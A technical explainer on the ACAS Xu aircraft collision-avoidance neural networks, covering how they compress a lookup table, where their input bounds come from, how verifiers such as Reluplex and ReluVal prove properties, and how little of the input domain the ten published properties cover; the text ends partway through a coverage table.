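# ACAS Xu: verifying neural networks over a whole operating envelope, and why the method does not carry over to perception

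## The collision-avoidance system and its five bounded inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) to determine whether the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) can hold its course or should turn away. It belongs to the ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has backed as the successor to TCAS, the alerting system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu can also advise turns. NASA's Ikhana drone carried it in a 2014 flight test.

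The turning logic of ACAS Xu is a very large table of numbers. To save memory, researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the table, and those networks became a standard test case in computer science. Each has five numerical inputs with known upper and lower limits, so a program can try to prove a statement about every possible input instead of testing samples. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, credit the system with spurring a significant body of research on verifying neural networks. But the studies differ considerably in how much of the input range they cover, and the approach has not carried over to networks that take camera images. Both facts result from what the five inputs are and why they have limits.

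### From a decision process to a table

The designers of ACAS X framed collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. A state describes an encounter at one moment. An action is one of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.0. The model assigns probabilities to where both aircraft may be a moment later. It penalizes outcomes the designers want to avoid, above all a near mid-air collision, but also needless alerts and advisories that switch between left and right. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes one such penalty. If the system has been advising a turn and the two aircraft would still pass within 4,000 ft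 on straight paths, COC incurs an extra penalty so that the alert does not end too early.

Dynamic programming solves the model before any flight takes place. With scores written as costs, the equation is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the next advisories a′. In words, the score of advisory *a* in state *s* is its immediate cost plus the expected cost of acting as well as possible from then on. The program starts with a rough guess for every score and applies the equation again and again until the numbers settle. On board, the computer only has to look up five scores and pick the best one.

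Seven variables make up the state. The limits below are those of the published networks.

| Variable | Meaning | Range or values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
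| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | Time until loss of vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 s |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right |

The first five variables describe the encounter as seen from above. τ adds the vertical dimension, with τ = 0 meaning that the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. The previous advisory is included for consistency, since without it the system could change its advisory every second.

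Dynamic programming needs a finite list of states, so the designers laid a grid over the seven variables. The table that Julian and co-authors worked from has 120 million grid points, with five scores at each. When a measured state falls between grid points, as it almost always does, the system uses the nearest one. To allow for sensor noise, a filter turns each measurement into a small set of sample states s_i with weights b(s_i), and the system issues the advisory with the best weighted total, Σ b(s_i) · Q(s_i, a). With several intruders, it computes the scores for each and combines them. Because the system combines scores across sample states and intruders, a compressed table has to preserve the scores themselves, and checking one output for one state does not establish which advisory the aircraft would receive.

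### From the table to forty-five networks

Dynamic programming produces a table of scores that takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers first shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly, which left over 2 GB. Certified avionics computers have far less memory. Julian and colleagues put the practical target for older hardware at 120 MB, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 MB as the memory of the latest variants of one manufacturer's flight management computer. Newer hardware could hold the table, but certifying it is slow and expensive.

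The first compression paper, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016), tests two methods. "Origami" compression folds the table along its symmetries and merges parts that are nearly alike. It shrank the table to between 173 and 813 MB, depending on how much error the user accepts. The other method used a neural network with seven inputs, one for each state variable, and about 600,000 parameters. The network took up 2.4 MB.

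In many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a network trained to approximate the table can get every score almost right and still rank the wrong advisory first. When the researchers trained on ordinary squared error, the network matched the table's choice in only 72 to 74 percent of the states that call for a turn. They then penalized errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or one of the others look better. This raised the agreement on turns to between 90 and 94 percent, and the network's choice differed from the table's in about 2 percent of all states.

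In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the table it was copying, with a near mid-air collision probability of 1.27 in 10,000 compared with 1.55 in 10,000 for the table. Julian and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the network sometimes alerts a little sooner because it is a continuous function, whereas the table jumps from one grid point to the next. They also noted that their encounters were mostly near misses, which leaves open how the two would compare in ordinary traffic.

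Speed was the remaining problem. The 2018 paper reported that the network took fifty times as long to run as the table, and the system may have to handle up to 30 intruders, with hundreds of evaluations, within one second. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the training data by τ and a_prev, and trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of nine τ values and five previous advisories. Only one network runs for any given state, which brought the running time to 3 percent below the table's.

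The array of networks removes two of the seven inputs by using them to select which network to run. This first partition was made for speed, not to help with proof. In simulation, the first version of the array had more near mid-air collisions than the table (1.85 against 1.47 in 10,000). Two changes reduced the figure to 1.45, though reversals remained somewhat more common than with the table. The first change removed the extra penalty on COC from the training data, because its sharp edges were hard for a network to fit, and added it back by formula after the network had run. The second made training take account of certain adjustments made to the scores at run time. In that design, ordinary code outside the network makes part of the decision, so a proof about the network alone does not cover that part.

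Most later work uses the array of networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published with their verification program in *Reluplex*. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, one score per advisory. The units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The lowest score marks the best advisory, whereas in the 2018 compression paper the highest does. The 2018 paper also describes networks with 45 units per layer, so its simulation results did not come from the published files.

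Published sizes for the table and the networks vary, mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of dynamic programming | Hundreds of GB | Julian and colleagues, 2018 |
| Thinned table, 600 million scores | Over 2 GB | Julian and colleagues, 2018 |
| Uncompressed table data on disk | 3.23 GB | Julian and colleagues, 2016 |
| Single network, in memory | 2.4 MB | Julian and colleagues, 2016 |
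| Single network, saved as text | 5 MB | Julian and colleagues, 2016 |
| Array of 45 networks | Under 3 MB | Katz and colleagues |

The array and the single network are almost the same size because they have almost the same number of parameters. Each of the array's 45 published networks has 13,305 parameters, for a total of just under 600,000.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) used five tables of 944 MB, one for each previous advisory. Each covers about 90 million states, on a grid of 41 values for distance, 39 for each angle, 12 for each speed and 10 for time. Together they cover some 450 million states, nearly four times as many as the table that Julian and co-authors compressed, so they are evidently not the same table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues also compared five of the published networks with their tables,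 state by state. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 percent of the states where the table returns COC, but on only 57 to 70 percent of those where it calls for a turn and an error could be dangerous. Some of the shortfall may come from judging the networks against a table they were never trained on.

In flight τ can take any value, but the array has networks for only nine. The table uses the nearest grid point, and Julian and colleagues state no separate rule for the array. If the same rule applies, a τ of 28 seconds selects the 20-second network and a τ of 32 seconds selects the 40-second network. The system does not blend the two networks' outputs, so the advisory can change abruptly as τ passes 30 seconds, and a proof about one network holds only when the system selects that network. Boniol and colleagues doubt that τ was the right variable to split the networks by, because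 in their exact encoding of the tables it had little influence on the advisory compared with the other variables.

### Where the bounds come from

Fixing τ and a_prev leaves five continuous inputs. MathWorks' MATLAB example *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the five ranges given above and cites one of the published network files as their source. Katz and colleagues use the same limits to state a property over every input of a network. They do not derive the limits, but most have a natural interpretation.

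The bounds on the two angles need no engineering argument, because every direction in the plane can be written as an angle between −π and π. However, an intruder directly behind the ownship is at both θ = π and θ = −π. The network treats these as different inputs, at opposite ends of the interval, and nothing in its structure forces it to give the same advisory for both.

The distance limit of 60,760 ft is ten nautical miles, to within about a foot. It looks like a surveillance range, the distance within which the system should be tracking an intruder. Two aircraft closing head-on would cover it in about a minute at 500 ft/s each, or in about 25 seconds at 1,200 ft/s each, the top speed in the table. Claims about this range do not apply to an intruder 70,000 ft away.

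The five inputs are shifted and rescaled before they enter a network. For four of them, the scaling constant that MathWorks lists is exactly the width of the input's range. The stated range for distance is 0 to 60,760 ft, but its scaling constant is 60,261, which is 60,760 minus 499. This suggests that the training data started at 499 ft, just inside the 500 ft of horizontal separation that commonly defines a near mid-air collision. If so, the networks extrapolate at any shorter distance.

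The speed limits reflect what aircraft can do. The upper limit of 1,200 ft/s, about 710 knots, is faster than sound at sea level and well above an airliner's cruising speed. The ownship's lower limit of 100 ft/s, about 59 knots, fits a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving to stay up. An intruder may be a balloon or a hovering helicopter, so its range starts at zero.

Taken together, the limits turn the inputs of each network into a box in five dimensions:

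[0, 60760] × [−π, π] × [−π, π] × [100, 1200] × [0, 1200]

The input space of the array is 45 copies of this box. It contains infinitely many points, so nobody can test them all, but its size is finite and a finite number of smaller boxes can cover it. Any five numbers within the limits describe two aircraft at a certain distance, on certain headings and at certain speeds, and an engineer can say what a sensible advisory would be.

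### A standard table and experimental networks

The US standards body RTCA published DO-386, the aviation standard for ACAS Xu, in late 2020, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Detect and Avoid Goes Autonomous*. Its European counterpart is ED-275. Both documents standardise a system built on tables. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) lists the huge table among the drawbacks of the current specification. The standard system can issue vertical advisories, horizontal advisories or both at once, according to NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project*, while the networks cover only turns.

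The networks are an early research prototype, as Katz and colleagues say themselves. Their file names carry the label "run2a", and ACAS Xu went through numbered runs during its development. Wu (2018) evaluated Run 3, and the NASA project later tested Run 5 with human operators. If the label follows the same numbering, the networks copy a table several revisions older than the one in the standard.

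No network version appears to have entered service. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented. Eight years later Boniol and colleagues still describe the networks as proposed by researchers, but call the tables certified and in operational use. How widely the tables are used is less clear, since Christensen and colleagues regard them as too large for current avionics. Their own networks compress HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems in the style of ACAS X.

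### What a claim about the networks can cover

A *property* is a statement that every input in a given region yields an output of a given kind. The region is the property's *precondition*. Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, and one of them will do as an example. Its precondition is an intruder nearly straight ahead and flying towards the ownship:

- ρ between 1,500 and 1,800 ft
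- θ between −0.06 and 0.06 rad, or about 3.4 degrees to either side
- ψ at least 3.10 rad, which is within 2.4 degrees of the exact opposite heading
- v_own at least 980 ft/s and v_int at least 960 ft/s

The property states that COC does not have the lowest score for any such input, so the network never returns "clear of conflict". A proof covers all of the infinitely many points in the region, including those that simulations would miss. It does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. At these speeds the gap closes in less than a second, which is too short for a turn of 3 degrees per second to make much difference. The property tests whether the network's output makes sense, and showing that the aircraft are safe in flight requires a separate argument about how they move.

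*Local robustness*, by contrast, applies around one chosen input x. It requires the network to return the same advisory for every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most a small number δ. If x describes an intruder 1,650 ft away, dead ahead and closing, and δ is 0.01 on the rescaled inputs, the condition covers changes of up to about 600 ft in distance, 3.6 degrees in each angle, 11 ft/s in the ownship's speed and 12 ft/s in the intruder's. A network can meet this condition and still give the wrong advisory, and the condition does not cover encounters elsewhere in the box.

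The *declared domain* is the set of inputs that a claim covers. For a claim about a whole ACAS Xu network, it is the five-dimensional box. For a claim about the whole array, it is all 45 copies of that box. The precondition in the example covers a very small part of one box, so proving that property leaves almost all of the declared domain unverified.

The *operating envelope* is wider still, covering all the conditions in which the system is meant to work, as defined by the aviation standard or the designer. For ACAS Xu these include encounters with several intruders, noisy measurements and vertical manoeuvres, none of which is an input to the networks, and the standards set their own ranges. A proof over every point of the box would therefore cover the whole declared domain but leave part of the operating envelope unverified.

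## How splitting the input space turns bounds into a proof

Running a network once gives its output for one input, but a proof has to cover every input that satisfies the precondition. A verifier (a program that checks whether a network has a given property) therefore computes bounds, which are limits that the outputs stay within for every input in a box. If the bounds are tight enough, they prove the property for the whole box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and computes new bounds for each.

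### Passing a box through the layers

The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic. The verifier replaces each input number with an interval and carries out the network's calculations on intervals. Multiplying [a, b] by a positive weight w gives [wa, wb]. A negative weight swaps the ends and gives [wb, wa]. The verifier adds intervals by adding their lower ends and their upper ends separately. A ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. After the last layer, every score has a lower and an upper bound.

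A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents a verifier called ReluVal and shows that interval bounds are sound. With the operations above, the result for a box always contains the result for any smaller box inside it. A single point x is a box of zero width, for which interval arithmetic returns exactly f(x). So f(x) lies within the bounds of every box that contains x, provided that the program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

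Sound bounds can still be too wide to be useful. Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

on the interval [−1, 1]. It is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, and Katz and colleagues use it as their running example. They describe its output as identical to its input, which is true only when x is not negative. In fact the network computes the absolute value of x. The claim that f(x) is at most 1 on [−1, 1] is therefore true, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it in one pass:

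| Box | Bounds on ReLU(x) | Bounds on ReLU(−x) | Bounds on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |

f(x) could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The calculation tracks a separate range for each hidden unit but not the fact that both units depend on the same x, so it adds two maxima that cannot occur together. This is called the dependency problem. Splitting the input range at zero removes the problem here, because in each half one of the two units is always zero.

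The bounds for the two halves together prove the claim for all of [−1, 1], because every real number in the interval lies in at least one half and the bounds for that half hold at every point in it. The same reasoning works in five dimensions. The boxes may overlap, but they must leave no gaps. No test set, however large, can prove the claim on its own, because a ReLU network's output can rise and fall again between two neighbouring tests. Tests would prove it only if combined with a limit on how fast the output can change, and that limit is also a bound over a region.

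Suppose the claim were that f(x) is at most 0.9, which is false. The upper bound on [0, 1] is 1, so the box stays undecided. ReluVal also runs the network at the midpoint of each undecided box, here 0.5, and finds no violation. It halves the box and proves the claim on [0, 0.5], but not on [0.5, 1]. Two more cuts lead to [0.875, 1], whose midpoint is a counterexample because f(0.9375) = 0.9375. Running the network once on that input confirms it.

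Properties of the ACAS Xu networks compare several scores. To prove that COC never has the lowest score in a box, a verifier can show that one other advisory scores lower throughout the box, by finding a negative upper bound on that advisory's score minus COC's. The advisory that scores lower than COC may be strong left in one box and strong right in the next, so smaller boxes help even when the bounds are exact.

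### Tighter bounds without more cuts

Splitting takes time, so verifiers also try to lose less information as they compute bounds through the layers. ReluVal uses symbolic intervals, which store each bound as a linear expression in the inputs for as long as possible. Wang and colleagues illustrate them with a toy steering network whose inputs are a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. Its two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and its output is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the output is at most 20. Plain intervals give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], whose upper bound is too high to prove it. Subtracting the expressions first gives x + 2y, whose range is [6, 16], which proves the property without splitting.

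This works because both hidden units are positive over the whole box, so the ReLUs change nothing. When a ReLU's input can take either sign, ReluVal replaces the symbolic bounds with numeric ones, zero and the largest possible value. Both units of the absolute-value network have inputs that can take either sign on [−1, 1], so symbolic intervals also give [0, 2] there. On the networks that Wang and colleagues tested, symbolic intervals removed about 86 percent of the overestimation.

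A linear relaxation retains more. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These three inequalities describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, credit this relaxation to a verifier called Planet. In the absolute-value network, the relaxation gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The right-hand sides add up to 1, which proves the original claim without splitting the input space.

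*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) describes ReluVal's successor, which combines symbolic intervals with linear relaxation. The verifier α,β-CROWN also computes linear bounds and splits the input box when they are too loose. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that a linear function fits a curved or bent one better over a smaller region, so each split also tightens the relaxation.

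### Fixing ReLUs instead of cutting inputs

The looseness comes from ReLUs whose inputs can take either sign. A verifier can therefore split on a ReLU directly. In the *active* case the unit's input is at least zero and its output equals its input. In the *inactive* case the input is at most zero and the output is zero. Once every ReLU is fixed one way or the other, the whole network is a linear function on the inputs that fit the choice, and a linear program can decide the property there exactly. (A linear program asks for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, and fast algorithms for it exist.)

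The absolute-value network has two ReLUs, so there are four cases. If only ReLU(x) is active, x lies in [0, 1] and f(x) = x. If only ReLU(−x) is active, x lies in [−1, 0] and f(x) = −x. The other two cases leave only x = 0. The maximum over all four is 1. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, avoids most of these cases by postponing the choice. It looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the conclusion. If it rules out every case, the property holds. The name combines ReLU with simplex, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts from an assignment of numbers that may violate some limits and repairs one violation at a time. Reluplex treats ReLUs the same way. It gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and temporarily allows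 the output variable to differ from what the ReLU would produce for that input.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the absolute-value network, asking for an input between 0 and 1 with an output between 0.5 and 1:

1. All variables start at zero. The output is below 0.5, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so the algorithm also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
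2. Every linear condition now holds, but the first ReLU has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. Reluplex repairs it by raising its input to 0.5.
3. That input should equal x, which is still zero. Simplex sets x to 0.5, and the input of the second ReLU, which should equal −x, becomes −0.5.
4. The second ReLU has an output of 0, which is correct for a negative input. All conditions hold, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

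Reluplex never had to decide in advance which ReLUs were active. But its repairs can repeat endlessly, because restoring a linear equation may break the ReLU it has just repaired. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the ReLU into its active and inactive cases when the count reaches a threshold. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five after some experimentation.

Between these steps, Reluplex tightens the bounds on its variables, which often determines whether a ReLU is active or inactive without a split. Suppose it searches [−1, 1] for an output of at least 1.1. Neither ReLU can contribute more than 1, so each must contribute at least 0.1, and both must be active. The first then requires x ≥ 0.1 and the second requires x ≤ −0.1, which no x satisfies. The same steps work for any target above 1, so they prove the original claim. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz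 and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for bound tightening to determine the rest.

A contradiction can also let Reluplex undo several splits at once. If the contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, Reluplex undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth without exploring their other branches.

### When the search is certain to end

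A sound verifier may still stop without an answer. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Reluplex is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs and the cap on repairs forces a split whenever progress stalls. At worst, it fixes every ReLU as active or inactive and solves one linear program for each combination. Simplex finishes each program if it chooses its steps by a suitable rule. This guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but the published program used floating-point numbers.

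Cutting the input box has no such end point, because a box can always be halved again. Wang and colleagues prove that the bounds still converge. If the verifier cuts every input's range into N equal parts, the excess width of the output bounds is at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant of the network that limits how fast the output interval can grow with the input interval. A property that holds with some margin m therefore needs only finitely many boxes, since any N above 2Lw/m is enough. The verifier will also eventually find a counterexample to a false property if it keeps cutting every undecided box along all its inputs. The network is continuous, so a small region of violations surrounds any counterexample, and the midpoint of some box will land in that region.

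The exception is a property that holds with no margin. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, so it is at most zero on [0, 1], but plain interval arithmetic gives each box an upper bound equal to the box's width. Halving the boxes shrinks this bound but never brings it to zero. Symbolic intervals would solve this case by cancelling the two terms, but they do not remove the problem in general. In several dimensions, the surface where a ReLU switches on is usually slanted relative to the sides of the boxes, so some box will straddle it however small the boxes become. The claim that the absolute value is at most 1 also has no margin, but bisection proved it because the cut fell exactly where the ReLUs switch.

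ReluVal stops after a preset number of rounds and reports a timeout. The property is then undecided for the region as a whole, but the proof still holds for every box already verified.

### What NP-completeness implies for 300 units

Katz and colleagues also argued that the underlying problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given ReLU network has any input that satisfies a given set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. A solution to a problem in NP is quick to check once found. A fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

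The argument translates 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations. Solving it means choosing values that make at least one item in every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause without negations, a few units compute 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 1 if any of the three inputs is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The output is the sum of the values for all clauses, so the formula has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes the output equal the number of clauses.

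This requires inputs that are exactly or nearly 0 or 1, but network inputs can be any real number. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out that the extra units Katz and colleagues added to restrict the inputs let through every value between 0 and 1. They instead use ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), the absolute-value network shifted by ½, which equals ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also close a gap in the proof that the problem belongs to NP, so the theorem still holds, and show that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

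If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, the NP-completeness of verification rules out a method that runs in polynomial time on every network. It does not predict how long a particular network will take. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. For a limit of 300, this does not guarantee a practical running time, because the constant factor may be as large as 2³⁰⁰.

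The number of inputs also matters. The hard networks in the proof have one input for every variable of the formula, while an ACAS Xu network has five. With five inputs, most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs cannot occur. The 50 units of the first layer can divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, and each later layer can divide every piece by at most the same factor. Six layers therefore allow at most about 2 × 10³⁸ combinations, which is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to list. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the running time of any method must grow with the number of inputs essentially as fast as that of simple enumeration. Verifying a 300-unit network therefore depends on bounds that rule out enormous numbers of combinations at once, and only experiments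 can show whether they do.

### Choosing where to cut

The number of boxes the verifier needs depends heavily on where it cuts. In the toy steering network, plain intervals gave an upper bound of 22, above the limit of 20. Cutting the angle at 3 gives upper bounds of 16 and 20 for the two halves, which proves the property. Cutting the distance at 5 gives 20 and 21, so the half with the bound of 21 needs further work.

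The rule that takes the least computation is to halve the longest side of the box. Here that side is the angle, whose range is twice as wide. But *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't account for how the network depends on each input. The choice of side also depends on the units. With distance in feet and angles in radians, a verifier would almost always split distance, so the rule makes sense only on rescaled inputs.

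ReluVal multiplies the width of each side by a bound on how steeply the output changes along it, and cuts the side with the largest product. In the steering example, the products are 2 for distance and 8 for angle, so it cuts the angle. Compared with cutting the inputs in turn, this reduced the average number of successive cuts by 11 percent and the running time by up to 96 percent. The number of boxes can double with each level of cutting, so a small reduction in depth can remove many boxes. ReluVal also looks for inputs along which the output only rises or only falls throughout the box. The output's extremes then lie at the two ends of that side, so ReluVal checks the ends instead of cutting the side.

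Steepness is an imperfect guide, since an output can depend steeply on an input that doesn't loosen the bounds. Bunel and colleagues instead try every possible cut with a fast, rough bounding method and keep the one that gives the best bound. On a sample of ACAS Xu properties, this needed about a tenth as many boxes as cutting the longest side. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) calculates how much each input, and each undecided ReLU, contributes to the size of the output bounds. It then splits whichever contributes most, so one search can split both inputs and ReLUs.

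Verifiers that split only on ReLUs have to choose among hundreds of them. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, chooses by estimating how much each ReLU affects the total constraint violation, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026). *Learning to Split* (2025) uses Marabou's rule for the first three splits and a policy trained by reinforcement learning for the rest.

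For networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, researchers have largely moved from splitting the input space to splitting ReLUs, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, both kinds of split are practical. When Bunel and colleagues changed only the kind of split on the ACAS Xu networks, performance hardly changed. Most of their speed-up came from recomputing all the bounds after every split and from choosing the splits well.

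## Ten properties proved by solvers, and how much of the domain they cover

In 2017, Katz and colleagues produced the first proofs about the published ACAS Xu networks by running Reluplex on ten properties. General-purpose solvers could barely handle networks of this size. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

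### What the ten properties require

In this table, the best advisory is the one with the lowest score, and the worst is the one with the highest. For properties 5 to 10, the last column gives the previous advisory and τ of the single network tested.

| No. | Precondition | Requirement | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 ft away and no faster than 60 ft/s; ownship at least 1,145 ft/s | COC's score is at most 1,500 | All 45 |
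| 2 | Same as property 1 | COC is not the worst | The 36 whose previous advisory is not COC |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 3.4° of dead ahead, heading within 2.4° of opposite; both aircraft fast | COC is not the best | 42 |
| 4 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 3.4° of dead ahead, on exactly the ownship's heading but slower | COC is not the best | The same 42 |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 ft away, 11° to 23° to the left, heading within 0.3° of opposite; both aircraft at most 400 ft/s | Strong right is the best | COC, 0 s |
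| 6 | Intruder 12,000 to 62,000 ft away, at least 40° off the nose, heading within 0.3° of opposite | COC is the best | COC, 0 s |
| 7 | Any input | Neither strong turn is the best | COC, 100 s |
| 8 | Intruder behind and to the right, heading within 5.7° of the ownship's; both aircraft at least 600 ft/s | COC or weak left is the best | Weak left, 100 s |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000 to 7,000 ft away, 8° to 23° to the right, heading within 0.6° of opposite; both aircraft at most 150 ft/s | Strong left is the best | Weak right, 5 s |
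| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 ft away, at least 40° to the left, heading within 0.6° of opposite; both aircraft fast | COC is the best | Strong left, 20 s |

Properties 3 and 4 leave out the three networks with a previous advisory of COC and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. When the aircraft are at least a minute from losing vertical separation, COC may be a sensible answer even if the intruder is directly ahead.

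Some of these preconditions are much narrower than their plain-language descriptions. In their introduction, Katz and colleagues write that they proved the networks always return COC if the intruder is sufficiently far away. Only properties 6 and 10 fit this description, but both also require the intruder to fly within a fraction of a degree of the opposite heading. They cover only one side of that heading, where ψ is just above −π, and omit values just below π. Properties 5 and 9 have the same gap.

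Property 5 covers intruders 250 to 400 ft away. If the training data did start at 499 ft, the proof applies to a region where the network had no training examples.

### Outcomes and running times

| No. | Outcome in 2017 | Reluplex time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2 | Violated on 35, proved on 1 | 23 hours for the 35, 8 minutes for the 1 |
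| 3 | Proved on 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Proved on 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Katz and colleagues tested 171 pairs of property and network. Reluplex proved that the property held for 130 pairs, reported violations for 36 and ran out of time on five. The 166 answers took about ten days of computing. On average, a proof took five minutes per network for property 4 and nearly three hours for property 1.

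Katz and colleagues judged the violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and property 2 covers only networks whose previous advisory was a turn. This bias explains why COC might not come first for a distant intruder, but it explains less well why COC would come last. They treated the violation of property 8 as a real fault. At the input Reluplex found, the network disagreed with the reference table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Disagreeing with the table is different from breaking a property, since the table itself breaks some of the ten.

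Two of the 35 violations of property 2 were false alarms. Reluplex checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but this did not catch everything. Wang and colleagues found that the two counterexamples came from rounding and that property 2 holds on both networks. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* reports the same. The corrected count is 33 networks that violate property 2 and three that satisfy it. A false proof would be much harder to notice than a false alarm, which anyone can detect fairly easily by running the network on the supposed counterexample.

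### The share of the input domain

Each precondition is a box inside the network's five-dimensional domain, or in the case of property 6 two boxes, so its share of the volume is a product of five fractions:

share = (Δρ / 60,760) × (Δθ / 2π) × (Δψ / 2π) × (Δv_own / 1,100) × (Δv_int / 1,200)

Δ is the width of the precondition along that input. Property 1, for example, covers distances from 55,948 to 60,760 ft, a width of 4,812 ft, or 0.0792 of the range. It allows all angles, so both angle fractions are 1. It covers 55 ft/s of the 1,100 ft/s range for the ownship's speed and 60 ft/s of the 1,200 ft/s range for the intruder's, or 0.05 of each. The product is 0.0792 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000198, or about 0.02 percent of the domain.

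| No. | ρ | θ | ψ | v_own | v_int | Share of one network's domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.0792 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.00494 | 0.0191 | 0.00662 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 in 40 million |
| 4 | 0.00494 | 0.0191 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.0833 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.00247 | 0.0318 | 0.000796 | 0.273 | 0.333 | 1 in 176 million |
| 6 | 0.803 | 0.777 | 0.000796 | 1 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
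| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0318 | 0.545 | 0.5 | 0.11% |
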